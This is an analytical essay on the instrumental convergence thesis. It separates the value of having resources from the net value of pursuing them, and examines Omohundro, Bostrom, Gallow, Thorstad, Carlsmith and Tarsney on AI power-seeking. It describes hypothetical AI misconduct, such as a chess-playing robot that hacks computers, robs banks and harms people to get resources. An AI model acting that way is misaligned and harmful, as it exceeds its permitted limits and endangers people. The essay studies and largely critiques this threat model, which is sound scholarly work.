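# Are resources still worth acquiring once the costs and risks of getting them are counted?

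## What the weak thesis says about having resources and about pursuing them

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims would find many of the same things useful. A person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to win an election would both do better with more money and more helpers, and both would need to stay alive to get far. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea because it seems to let them make predictions about machines whose aims nobody knows yet. One of their standard examples is resources, such as matter, energy, computing power and money.

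The name covers claims of very different strength. The weak thesis is that more resources would be useful for almost any final goal. It doesn't specify how useful they would be or what an agent would have to give up to get them. The strong thesis is that agents with most final goals will pursue resources to a degree that endangers others. Accepting the weak thesis doesn't commit someone to the strong one, because the weak thesis covers only whether resources would be good to have. It leaves out that getting them takes time, may not work, and may start a fight with whoever has them now.

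### Goals and expected utility

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it leads to something else. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to do it, but people with all sorts of aims do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of those aims. Writers in this field use "agent" loosely. The computer scientist Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, extends the reasoning to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. Saying that one of these "wants" an outcome may mean only that its behaviour is easiest to predict by assuming it aims for that outcome.

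To get from goals to actions, most of these writers borrow a model from economics. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for the outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers, with each outcome *o* weighted by how probable it is if the agent does *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected-utility maximiser takes the action for which this sum is largest. The usual argument for this model, given by Omohundro (2009) in *AGI-08 Talk*, is that an agent that departs from it can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever and pay for every trip.

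For resources, the important word is "largest". An action can serve a goal better than doing nothing, and the agent will still pass it over if another action is better. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defends the idea but warns about this point. A 20,000-dollar plane ticket would help somebody who needs to get to San Francisco, but it is the wrong one to buy if another seller charges 400 dollars. On Arbital's definition, a strategy is convergent only if the best available plan for most goals includes it, so showing that it beats doing nothing is not enough. Saying that an action helps means little without naming its baseline, the alternative it is compared with.

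### From "useful" to "likely to be pursued"

The claim about resources goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2007 conference paper printed in 2008 and usually cited by that year. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. All computation and physical action need space, time, matter and free energy, so "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted in Arbital). That sentence is the weak thesis almost word for word, but the claim about drives goes further, because a drive is a tendency to act.

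A later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), spells out the step. Most goals require resources and more resources usually allow better outcomes, so a system that maximises expected utility will develop subgoals of getting them. The example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so Omohundro concludes that its harmless-looking goal motivates breaking into computers and robbing banks. By 2016, Omohundro had reduced the argument to the claim that a chess player should "try to get more resources" if having them would make the player's game stronger.

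The if-clause is about having a resource and the then-clause is about getting it, so the condition can be true even when the advice is bad. Suppose a club chess player has a tournament tomorrow morning. A faster computer would improve her preparation, but if the nearest shop is three hours away, she should stay at home and study openings.

It is easy to miss that resources can be useful to have but not worth pursuing, partly because the best-known claim of this kind is about staying switched on, which is nearly always worth pursuing when it is useful. If being switched off means never playing chess again, a chess player has reason to give up almost anything to stay switched on. Extra resources only improve the position of a player who is already playing chess, so they justify a more limited sacrifice.

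Bostrom named the thesis and gave it the wording that most later authors quote. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent because, across many different final goals and situations, attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". The same sentence continues, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents." Resource acquisition is last on his list of such values, after self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement and better technology.

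The sentence uses "implying that" to move from a comparison of two states of the world, one in which the agent has attained the thing and one in which it has not, to a prediction about behaviour. Making that prediction also requires knowing what the agent would go through to get from the poorer state to the richer one and what else it could have done in the meantime, and the sentence includes neither.

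More recent authors often define the thesis only as a claim about usefulness and leave the forecast that AIs will pursue what is useful to a following sentence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define it as the claim that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals, then add that, given this, "we might expect" advanced goal-directed systems to pursue them. Their example is an AI that wants to prove theorems and could spend money on research assistants or computing infrastructure. They do not say where it would get the money. They do allow exceptions for some goals, since resources help less if the goal is to do nothing. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI, opens its argument by stating that matter and energy are useful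 for almost every goal. The next sentence is about "the work of securing resources". Securing them does take work, which the opening statement leaves out.

### Where the inference can fail

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. Both concern Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. The *convergent instrumental value thesis* is that having resources, technology, power and the like would likely be instrumentally valuable for Sia. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that pursuing them will likely be instrumentally rational for Sia. Gallow finds the value thesis plausible for some items on Bostrom's list, and true by definition on some definitions of "power", but denies that the thesis about pursuit follows from it.

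Gallow's own life is the counterexample. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow pursue various ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail anyway. More generally, the value of a resource is not enough to determine whether pursuing it is rational. That also depends on what the pursuit requires giving up, how likely it is to succeed or fail, how bad failure would be, and the same facts about every alternative.

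Gallow also explains why the inference looks better than it is. In informal discussion, people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to get resources. They might mean that it would be better off with them, or that it would be rational for it to pursue them. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker makes the claim about pursuit, retreats to the more easily defended claim about being better off when challenged, and later returns to the first. This is a fair warning about the phrase, but it doesn't show whether the claim about pursuit is true. Gallow spends the rest of the paper testing that claim directly, on an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

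Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the same sentence at the same point and adds a third claim. *Goal Realization* is the claim that several values would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from instrumental convergence needs the third claim. Most people sometimes pursue money, Thorstad argues, but very few pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, let alone seek control of the world.

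| | Having resources would help | Agents will pursue them | Agents will pursue them to a catastrophic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's sentence | before "implying that" | after "implying that" | absent |
| Gallow | convergent instrumental value thesis | instrumental convergence thesis proper | absent |
| Thorstad | Goal Realization | Goal Pursuit | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |
| Names used here | weak thesis | | strong thesis |

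The middle column does not show a small difference between the two theses. Gallow's is about what it would be rational for Sia to do, while Thorstad's is about what agents are likely to do. These are the same for an ideal expected-utility maximiser but may differ for actual systems, and Thorstad notes in passing that it may not be obvious that artificial agents fit the model at all.

Thorstad's reason for doubting the move to Goal Pursuit also differs from Gallow's. Thorstad observes that Goal Realization is about goals, while Goal Pursuit is about agents, who usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise these values, but he would not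 abandon them, even for a large instrumental gain.

### Costs and scruples

There is a good argument that these two objections are really one. An expected-utility maximiser has a single utility function, which covers everything it cares about. If Thorstad cares about fairness, outcomes in which he has robbed a bank get a lower utility, just as outcomes in which Gallow has spent forty years on a business do. Gallow comes close to saying this when he answers people who expect a superintelligence to face low costs. He remarks that "A cost is something you don't want", so any claim about an agent's costs is already a claim about its desires. A scruple would then be another cost, and Thorstad's bank robbery another case in which the resources are worth less than the cost of getting them.

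The two examples still differ in why each author doesn't pursue the resources. Thorstad could get away with his robbery, and it would take a single night rather than a career, so neither the risk of prison nor the time required explains why he refuses. Only his other goals do. Gallow's example involves nothing shameful, and he doesn't try because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure.

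Omohundro's chess robot is a useful test because it also robs banks. Its only goal is chess, and it is built with no regard for depositors. Omohundro explains its readiness to kill by saying that nothing in the chess utility function gives murder a negative weight, and he says in the earlier talk that such systems do not initially care whom they hurt in getting resources. Thorstad's objection does not apply to this robot, because it has no second goal that robbery could conflict with. Gallow's objection still applies. The robot cannot use the same processors to plan a robbery and play its best chess at the same time, and if it is caught, it will probably never play chess again. In Gallow's own example, the agent is just as single-minded. Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It would be irrational for her to hoard resources first, because that would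 keep you waiting.

The two objections have the same form but rest on different facts, so a reply to one does not answer the other. Gallow's objection is about time, effort and the chance of failure, which depend mostly on the agent's situation and skill, given that it wants anything at all. Thorstad's is about scruples, which depend on what else the agent wants. Much of the dispute about AI alignment is over whether future AI systems will lack human scruples. If they do, that answers Thorstad, but robbery could still be slow or dangerous. If a very capable agent could acquire resources almost without effort, that may answer Gallow, but the agent could still object to the method.

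Thorstad's gap closes only partly if "the agent's goal" means its whole utility function, fairness included. An agent that cares about fairness may object to the robbery but not to having the money. Having the money could then serve everything the agent cares about, taken together, even if it finds every available way of getting the money unacceptable. What remains of Thorstad's point is a special case of Gallow's, in which the cost lies in the means. Gallow's version is more basic for a thesis about almost any final goal, because it applies to agents with one goal as well as agents with many.

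### What the defenders had already said about cost

Omohundro, Bostrom and other defenders did consider the downsides of acquiring resources, though some dealt with them better than others.

Omohundro defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", a qualification that allows for engineers who build in a contrary goal. He also excepts some "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. He mentions cost in other contexts. His talk includes the proviso "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", but it applies to an agent's effort to rid itself of irrationality. The 2013 essay includes a principle for dividing resources among the parts of a system so that a little more of them would do the same good in every part. An agent could use a similar rule to decide when to stop gathering resources and use them instead, but Omohundro applies the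 principle to computation, memory, hardware and mathematical effort, not to acquisition. Of the writers considered here, he is the most exposed to Gallow's criticism. His conclusion about resources leaves out costs even though his premises allow for them, since an expected-utility maximiser counts costs by definition.

Bostrom's full discussion is much more careful than his summary sentence. An agent must weigh the benefits of a better technology against its costs, which include learning to use it and fitting it to what the agent already has. If knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, an agent may prefer to have less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. He also writes that agents without low-cost ways to acquire resources "may often find it not cost-effective to invest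 any present resources" in getting more. The same may hold for agents with rivals of similar strength, and an agent that arrives late may find no resources left.

He predicts unlimited acquisition for a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition and has technology that makes expansion easy. Even in the well-known case of an agent that wants only 32 paperclips, the agent goes on gathering resources to check and recheck its count provided there is "no relevant cost" in doing so. These conditions are in the pages around the official thesis, but readers quote the thesis itself, which covers them only with the phrase "a wide range of situations".

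Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that AI systems which plan strategically towards faulty objectives will tend to seek power, and he counts resources as a form of power. He says power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", so such systems will generally have incentives to gain it, "other things equal". On one reading, that qualifier leaves the question of cost largely unsettled, because the question is how unequal other things are. But Carlsmith also says that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, not a conceptual one, and he answers the objection that most people are not especially hungry for power. He writes that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar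 check.

Carlsmith's example of the check is very similar to Gallow's example of the billionaire, and they agree about what people do. Gallow concludes from the company that the value of wealth does not make people seek it, and Carlsmith concludes from the check that people will seek wealth when it is easy to get. Both conclusions are right, so anyone making an argument about AI has to say which case the AI would be in.

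Carlsmith's rule of prediction is that if seeking power in some circumstance would promote a system's objectives, and the system can recognise this, we should expect it to seek power there. The rule's plausibility depends on what "promote" means. If an action promotes an objective only when it serves that objective better than the alternatives, after costs, the rule follows almost directly from what it means to plan well. If it is enough that success would be useful, the rule has the same gap as Bostrom's sentence. Carlsmith lists this part of his argument among the places where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

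### Gross value and net value

Two terms distinguish these readings. The *gross value* of some resources to an agent is how much better it would do if someone gave them to it. The *net value* of acquiring them is the expected value of trying to get them, with all costs and risks included, minus the expected value of the best alternative action. The definition uses the value of trying because an agent can't choose whether its attempt succeeds. It subtracts the value of the best alternative for the reason illustrated by the 20,000-dollar ticket.

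A billion dollars has the same gross value to a person whether they would get it by building a company or by collecting a check across the street. But the net value of pursuing it is very different in the two cases, and net value guides the kind of agent that Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith describe.

Suppose a chess robot has 30 days to play and wins 4 games a day on its present computer, for a total of 120 wins. On a faster computer it would win 6 a day, or 180 in total if its owner installed the machine on the first morning, so the machine's gross value is 60 wins. Now suppose the robot has to get the machine itself, and that the attempt takes 10 days, during which it plays no chess, and succeeds three times in four. Success leaves 20 days at 6 wins a day, or 120 wins, and failure leaves 20 days at 4 wins a day, or 80. The expected total is 110 wins, 10 fewer than if the robot had kept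 playing on its present computer. If it had 90 days instead, the attempt would yield an expected 440 wins, compared with 360 from playing on. The robot's goal is the same and the machine's gross value is positive in both cases, but the robot should try to get the machine only when it has 90 days.

The weak thesis, as usually stated, is about gross value. It implies that the robot would benefit from having the machine, leaving aside what it takes to get it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) sets out to formalise the parallel claim about power and concludes that it contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction. Tarsney's main reason is that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. Cost is a separate reason for doubt, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on what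 counts as more power or more resources, because resources that would help with almost any final goal may still not be worth what an agent must spend and risk to get them.

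## The value of having more resources when they cost nothing

Suppose the owner of a chess robot installs a faster computer for it at the start, for free. The robot can still do everything it could do before, because it can leave the new computer off and play on the old one. If a plan that uses the new computer would win more games, the robot can follow that plan instead. Its expected number of wins is therefore at least as high as it would have been without the new computer.

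An agent that always takes its best option cannot end up worse off by getting more options, as long as it keeps the old ones. This is probably the strongest argument for the weak thesis, since it applies to any goal and doesn't depend on a forecast of what AI systems will be like. Economists have long made the same argument about goods, and decision theorists have made it about information.

### Unwanted goods and unwanted information

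Economists call the assumption behind the argument free disposal. It means that an agent can get rid of whatever it doesn't want at no cost. Yang (2012), in *Free disposal, monotonicity and equilibrium*, expresses its effect as a formula. Let u(A) be the utility an agent gets from a bundle of objects A if it has to keep them all. If it can discard objects for free, its utility becomes

û(A) = max { u(B) : B ⊆ A }

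With free disposal, a bundle is worth as much as the best selection from it. Adding an object creates new selections and removes none, so the bundle's value, û, never falls. One of Yang's imaginary traders values two objects together at 9, all three at 8 if it has to keep the third, and the third alone at −6. With free disposal, the trader can discard the third object, so all three together are worth 9 and the third alone is worth 0.

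The assumption of free disposal is sometimes false. Bergstrom's *Free Disposal* (2018) illustrates this with the shop in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where a sheep charges Alice fivepence farthing for one egg and twopence for two, but requires her to eat both if she buys two. Alice gives up a saving of more than threepence and buys one, because the eggs might not be nice and she would have to eat the second.

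Under Good's theorem, the version about information, an expected-utility maximiser never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good proved the theorem in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose a chess player can prepare one of two openings, and thinks her opponent is equally likely to be an attacking or a defensive player. The first opening wins 70% of games against an attacker and 30% against a defender. The second wins 40% and 70%. If she has to choose blind, she should take the second, which gives her a 55% chance. If a friend tells her which kind of opponent she faces, she can prepare the right opening in either case and have a 70% chance. In general, for acts *a* and possible findings *e*,

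Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

where each maximum is over the acts. On the right-hand side the agent settles on one act for all findings, and on the left it picks the best act for each. It could always pick the same act on the left too, so the left side can't be smaller. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent finds. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage giving the same reason before Good did: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Ignoring an observation does the same job here as throwing away an object does in Yang's formula.

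Good's theorem also has conditions. According to Wheeler, the agent must be certain that it will choose the best act after looking, its preferences must stay the same, and it must update its beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule. Looking must also not change the facts on which the choice depends. Some philosophers think these conditions hide a real problem. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, call the theorem an "apparent platitude" and argue that it may be false. They think you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's presuppositions to find out why.

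### Decision trees and random agents

Tarsney gives a more general version of the argument, which applies to anything that widens an agent's choices and is meant for agents whose goals are unknown. It uses decision trees, which branch from a single starting point. At some branching points the agent chooses the next branch, and at others chance determines it with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, and there must be at least three outcomes. A strategy is a complete plan for the tree and may include tossing coins. Each strategy gives every outcome a definite probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery.

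Each tree *t* therefore comes with a set of lotteries, L(*t*), that the agent could bring about by following some strategy. For an expected-utility maximiser, being at the start of the tree is worth exactly as much as the best lottery in L(*t*). Tarsney then treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, so that one position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries is larger in some suitable sense.

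To model ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, assigning each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The probability distribution must meet three conditions. It must be symmetric, so that swapping the numbers between outcomes leaves the probability unchanged and no outcome is favoured in advance. It must be regular, so that every region of possible utility functions with positive volume has some chance of containing the one drawn. And the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero, since such a system would hardly have goals. A random agent maximises the expected value of a utility function drawn in this way, and chooses at random between options it finds equally good. Tarsney assumes nothing else about the distribution, so the results hold for every distribution that meets these conditions.

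### Inclusion and interiority

Suppose a random agent runs a laboratory that will produce exactly one vaccine, against malaria, tuberculosis or dengue. The points of a triangle can represent all the lotteries over these three outcomes. Each corner represents the certainty of one vaccine. At every other point, more than one vaccine is possible, and the vaccines at nearer corners are more probable.

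At first the laboratory has samples for only malaria and tuberculosis. It can produce either vaccine for certain, or toss a coin between them, so its lotteries form one edge of the triangle. Then somebody donates dengue samples, and its lotteries cover the whole triangle. The gift benefits an agent that most wants the dengue vaccine. It neither helps nor harms an agent that most wants one of the other two, because the edge is still part of the triangle.

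Tarsney's Proposition 1 covers this situation. If the lotteries available in one tree are a proper subset of those available in another, a random agent is more likely than not, but not certain, to choose the tree with the larger set. In the laboratory, ignoring ties, dengue has a one-in-three chance of being the agent's favourite, by symmetry. Otherwise the agent is indifferent to the gift and tosses a coin, so the probability that it takes the samples is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3.

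The general proof first shows that no agent does worse with the larger set of lotteries, because it contains every lottery in the smaller one. The slightly harder step is to show that some random agents do strictly better. Agents can mix strategies by tossing coins, so each set of lotteries is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. Take any lottery that is in the larger set but not the smaller one. By a standard theorem of geometry, we can draw a straight boundary between that lottery and the smaller set. A utility function that increases as we cross the boundary towards the extra lottery ranks it above everything in the smaller set. Call the gap in expected utility δ. If we change the utility of each outcome by less than δ/2, the extra lottery still ranks above everything in the smaller set. The larger set is therefore strictly better for a whole region of utility functions, and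 regularity gives this region a positive probability. Agents outside the region either prefer the larger set too or are indifferent and toss a coin, so the probability that a random agent chooses the larger set is above one half.

Proposition 2 has a stronger condition and a stronger conclusion. Suppose the laboratory has samples for all three diseases but can't fully control which project succeeds. On its present budget, it can raise the chance of any one vaccine to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. On a larger budget, it could raise the chosen one to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. The lotteries available on the present budget form a triangle, and those available on the larger budget form a bigger triangle around it, with a gap on every side. In Tarsney's terms, the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one.

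In that case a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. To prove this, take the agent's best lottery in the smaller set. It lies in the interior of the larger set, so that set also contains every lottery close enough to it. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, which has probability zero, we can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and get a better lottery that is still in the larger set.

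So free resources never make an ideal agent worse off if the old lotteries remain available. Adding a new lottery makes some agents better off, and extending the set of lotteries in every direction makes almost all agents better off. Even then, the gain could be large or small. If the agent running the laboratory gives the three vaccines utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the larger budget raises its expected utility from 0.55 to 0.70. If the utilities are 1, 0.99 and 0.99, the increase is from 0.994 to 0.996. Both agents would accept the money as a gift, but the second would have little reason to make an effort to get it.

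### Birthday candles

Gallow thinks arguments of this type are too easy. If we define power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is useful by definition. Free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes from this that a superintelligence will carry candles or dance the Macarena.

Tarsney replies that the propositions are elementary but aren't true by definition, except perhaps in the sense in which all mathematics is. Gallow's "power" also depends on what the particular agent wants, whereas Tarsney compares sets of lotteries without mentioning anyone's goals. Elementary results about ideal cases can also be informative. Good's theorem, which concerns free information, and the theory of infinitely repeated games both help us understand real choices, even though information is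 almost never free and nobody plays a game infinitely many times. Tarsney adds that an agent that gains from a stronger position would accept some risk to reach it.

This reply works much better for Proposition 2 than for Proposition 1. A box of candles passes the inclusion test, since the agent can leave the candles unused and can probably use them to bring about some outcome it couldn't before. Suppose one random agent in a thousand would gain from the candles and the rest would toss a coin. Random agents would then choose the candles with probability 0.5005, which is above one half and so satisfies Proposition 1. Nearly all of that probability comes from coin tosses by agents who have no use for candles. This test therefore puts candles and electricity in the same class, which is what Gallow objected to.

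Because the weak thesis covers almost any goal, it requires something close to interiority. Candles don't have it, because they don't improve the chances of a malaria vaccine. Whether money, energy or computing power has it depends on facts about the world, not on a definition. According to Tarsney, survival fits the framework fairly well, since a dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living one can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits because the agent can act as if it had never received it. For all-purpose resources, Tarsney calls the connection "a bit more tenuous", because it takes quite a lot of idealisation to suppose that they improve an agent's chances of achieving *any* end.

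Interiority is stricter than the weak thesis requires. It implies that the agent's best achievable chance of every outcome goes up, including outcomes that hardly anyone would want. If the laboratory can already guarantee some outcome, such as burning down with no vaccine, then that lottery is a corner of the space of all lotteries, and no extra budget can add options on every side of it. An agent that wants the fire most gains nothing from the extra budget. The words "almost any" in the weak thesis allow for this exception, since it is one goal among a great many. The weak thesis therefore falls between the two propositions, because it claims more than that some agents would gain but less than that an agent would gain with probability 1.

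### Larger menus

All of this assumes that the agent can find its best option without effort. Gallow objects that choosing from a larger menu takes more deliberation, and that it isn't irrational to prefer a curated list.

Having more options seems to hurt people in some circumstances and not in others. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 63 experimental conditions with 5,036 participants and found that having more options had virtually no ill effect on average, though results varied a great deal between studies. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, did find a significant overall ill effect after accounting for variables that strengthen or weaken it.

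Having more options can make language models much less accurate. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models questions with exactly one right answer and varied the number of options. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 98.5% of the time from 5 options, 77.5% from 160 and 49.0% from 640. In tests on smaller models, padding the prompt with irrelevant text didn't produce the same steady decline, so prompt length can't be the whole explanation. The models also became more biased towards options near the top as the lists grew.

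These figures overstate how much deliberating over more options harms accuracy, because a list of five that is sure to contain the right diagnosis is also a strong hint. Even an ideal doctor who was unsure of the diagnosis would do worse with 640 candidates. Another of Lin and colleagues' experiments measures the harm more cleanly. They had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, choose within small groups of the same 160 options and then choose among the winners. Accuracy rose by roughly 20 percentage points on two different tasks. The model had the same options and the same information, so its original mistakes must have come from how it compared them. This remedy uses extra computation, which has to be weighed against the gain in accuracy.

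Software agents face a version of this problem when they choose among tools. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, estimate that each tool description takes up about 200 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so a list of 100 tools takes up 20,000 tokens before the model reaches the request. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the length of the list varied with the request, compared with 87.1% when the list always had five tools. But a list that is too short may leave out the right tool, and shortening the list takes work.

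The argument from unused options fails for real agents because ruling out options takes work. The chess robot can ignore a computer without opening the box, but a model with 640 possible diagnoses has to work out which 639 are wrong before it can ignore them. The propositions remain true of an ideal agent, but they assume that unwanted options can be discarded without effort, which is false for an agent whose thinking uses up resources.

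### Other people's reactions

Gallow mentions that having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition, which may affect even an agent that can think without effort. The clearest formal example, which Wheeler takes from the game theorist Martin Osborne, concerns information. Two players don't know which of two equally likely states they are in. The second player has a safe move, which gives a reasonably good payoff in both states, and two risky moves, each of which is the best move in one state and the worst in the other. While neither player knows the state, the second plays safe, the first cooperates, and each gets a payoff of 2.

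Now suppose the second player learns the state and the first player knows this. The first player predicts that the second will make whichever risky move suits the state, which would leave a cooperator with nothing. So the first player stops cooperating, and the second gets at most 1.5. The information was free and correct, but the second player is worse off, only because the first player knows she has it. If she had learned the state in secret, the first player would have kept cooperating and she would have got 3.

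Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore the observation doesn't help her, because she has no way to convince her opponent that she will. Owning more can also lead to a worse bargain in trade, but there the owner can fix the problem. Economists have constructed a case in which a trader with 20 units of one good faces a partner with 10 units of another. The trader ends up with 4 units of her own good and 2 of the other if she keeps her whole stock, but with 5 of each if she destroys half of it before the market opens, because scarcity drives up the price of what is left. As long as she can do that, starting with 20 units is no worse than starting with 10.

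Osborne thought that extra information could hurt in games but never in decisions that a person makes alone. Wheeler argues that it can also hurt a person deciding alone if their beliefs are ranges of probability instead of exact numbers. Such beliefs depart from the expected-utility model that the propositions assume, so Wheeler's argument limits how widely the propositions apply but doesn't contradict them.

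### Storage, upkeep and theft

Physical resources need space and maintenance, and some attract thieves. A person who wakes up to find a ton of gold in the garden has to guard it, or at least get rid of it in a way that potential burglars will notice. Leaving the gold unused gives no protection, because it attracts burglars whether or not its owner spends it.

Energy is on nearly every list of resources that any agent would want, but it too can be a burden. Sayers (2026) reports in *German Solar Farms Keep Being Switched Off* that Germany at times produces so much electricity that prices turn negative, and producers have to cut their output or pay others to take the power. By Bergstrom's reasoning, a good can't have a negative price in a competitive equilibrium if some firm can dispose of any amount of it without using other inputs or producing anything noxious, or if some consumer who still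 wants other things would find it harmless. If the electricity market is roughly competitive, then, a negative price is a sign that nobody connected to it can absorb more power for free at that moment.

### Refutations or omitted costs?

One could answer that the resources in these cases aren't really free. Wheeler describes the same defence of Good's theorem, in which every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. The defence is hard to refute, but if we count every harm from a resource as a cost and then claim only that costless resources do no harm, our claim can't be false, which is the same problem as in the birthday candles example.

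It is more useful to ask what happens when an agent is simply handed the resource, with its upkeep and its envious neighbours attached. These are costs of holding a resource, which a gift doesn't remove, as opposed to costs of getting it, which a gift does. Holding costs therefore belong in gross value, and gross value can be negative. For an ideal agent there is a limit to how negative it can be. If undoing the gift completely would cost the agent *d* units of utility, then

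gross value ≥ −*d*

because the agent can always pay *d* and return to where it was. For a spare computer *d* is close to zero. For surplus electricity at midday it may be substantial, and for knowledge that a rival knows you have, there may be no way to undo the gift at any price.

On this reading, the cases refute the claim that more resources can never hurt, but not the weak thesis, which requires only that the benefits of having a resource outweigh the drawbacks of holding it for almost any goal. The weak thesis seems right for ordinary amounts of money or computing power, since an agent can usually leave them unused or give them away. It is less clear for very large amounts, which are harder to hide and more likely to alarm other people.

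The argument is much harder to apply to getting resources than to holding them, because it requires that the old options remain available. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank them. A robot that has to get the faster computer itself misses the games it would have won in the meantime, and it can't recover them by leaving the new machine switched off.

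## Opportunity cost and effort

The games that a chess robot misses while it is getting a faster computer are an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best thing an agent gives up by spending its time and means on acquisition. Effort is a cost as well if it uses up something that the agent's goal needs, such as fuel or processor time, or if the agent simply dislikes it. The net value of acquiring a resource allows for both:

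net value = EU(attempt) − max EU(*b*)

The first term is the expected utility of trying to get the resource, with time and effort already deducted. The second term is the value of the best alternative, found by taking the maximum over all plans *b* that don't include the attempt.

Suppose an agent runs a workshop for 100 hours and wants to make as many units as it can. Its machine makes 1 unit an hour, and a second machine would double the rate. If somebody delivered the second machine at the start, output would rise from 100 units to 200, so the machine's gross value is 100 units. Now suppose the agent is sure it can get the machine itself, but the workshop must stand idle for 20 hours while it does. It then makes 2 units an hour for the remaining 80 hours, or 160 units. If the only alternative is to carry on with one machine, the second machine's net value is 60 units. If getting it takes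 60 hours, the agent makes only 80 units and the net value is −20. The net value is zero at 50 hours, which is the longest the agent would be willing to spend getting the machine.

If the machine were a gift, it would be worth 100 units, but an agent that has to stop work to get it gains only if this takes less than 50 hours. Each idle hour loses 2 units compared with the gift: 1 unit of ordinary production and the 1 extra unit the new machine would have added. In general, a resource that multiplies the rate of output by *k* is worth getting only if this takes less than a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of the available time. The limit is half the time for a resource that doubles output, and one eleventh for one that adds 10%.

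Subtracting the idle hours from the difference of 60 would count them twice, because the 160 units already leave them out and the 100 units already include what the old machine would have made in them. Any other resources used up by the effort do have to be subtracted. If fetching the machine burned fuel worth 15 units of output, the net value would be 45.

### Choosing a baseline

All these figures compare getting the machine with carrying on. Whether getting the machine helps depends on what we compare it with. If getting it takes 60 hours, the agent makes 80 more units than if it switched everything off, but 20 fewer than if it carried on.

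Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of promotion. An action promotes a goal if it advances that goal, and most philosophers accept that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) reads Bostrom's argument as resting on the claim that acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. This is much stronger than the weak thesis, which is only about having more resources, not about acquiring extreme amounts of them. Sharadin thinks a claim this alarming needs a proper account of what promotion is, even if it sounds plausible.

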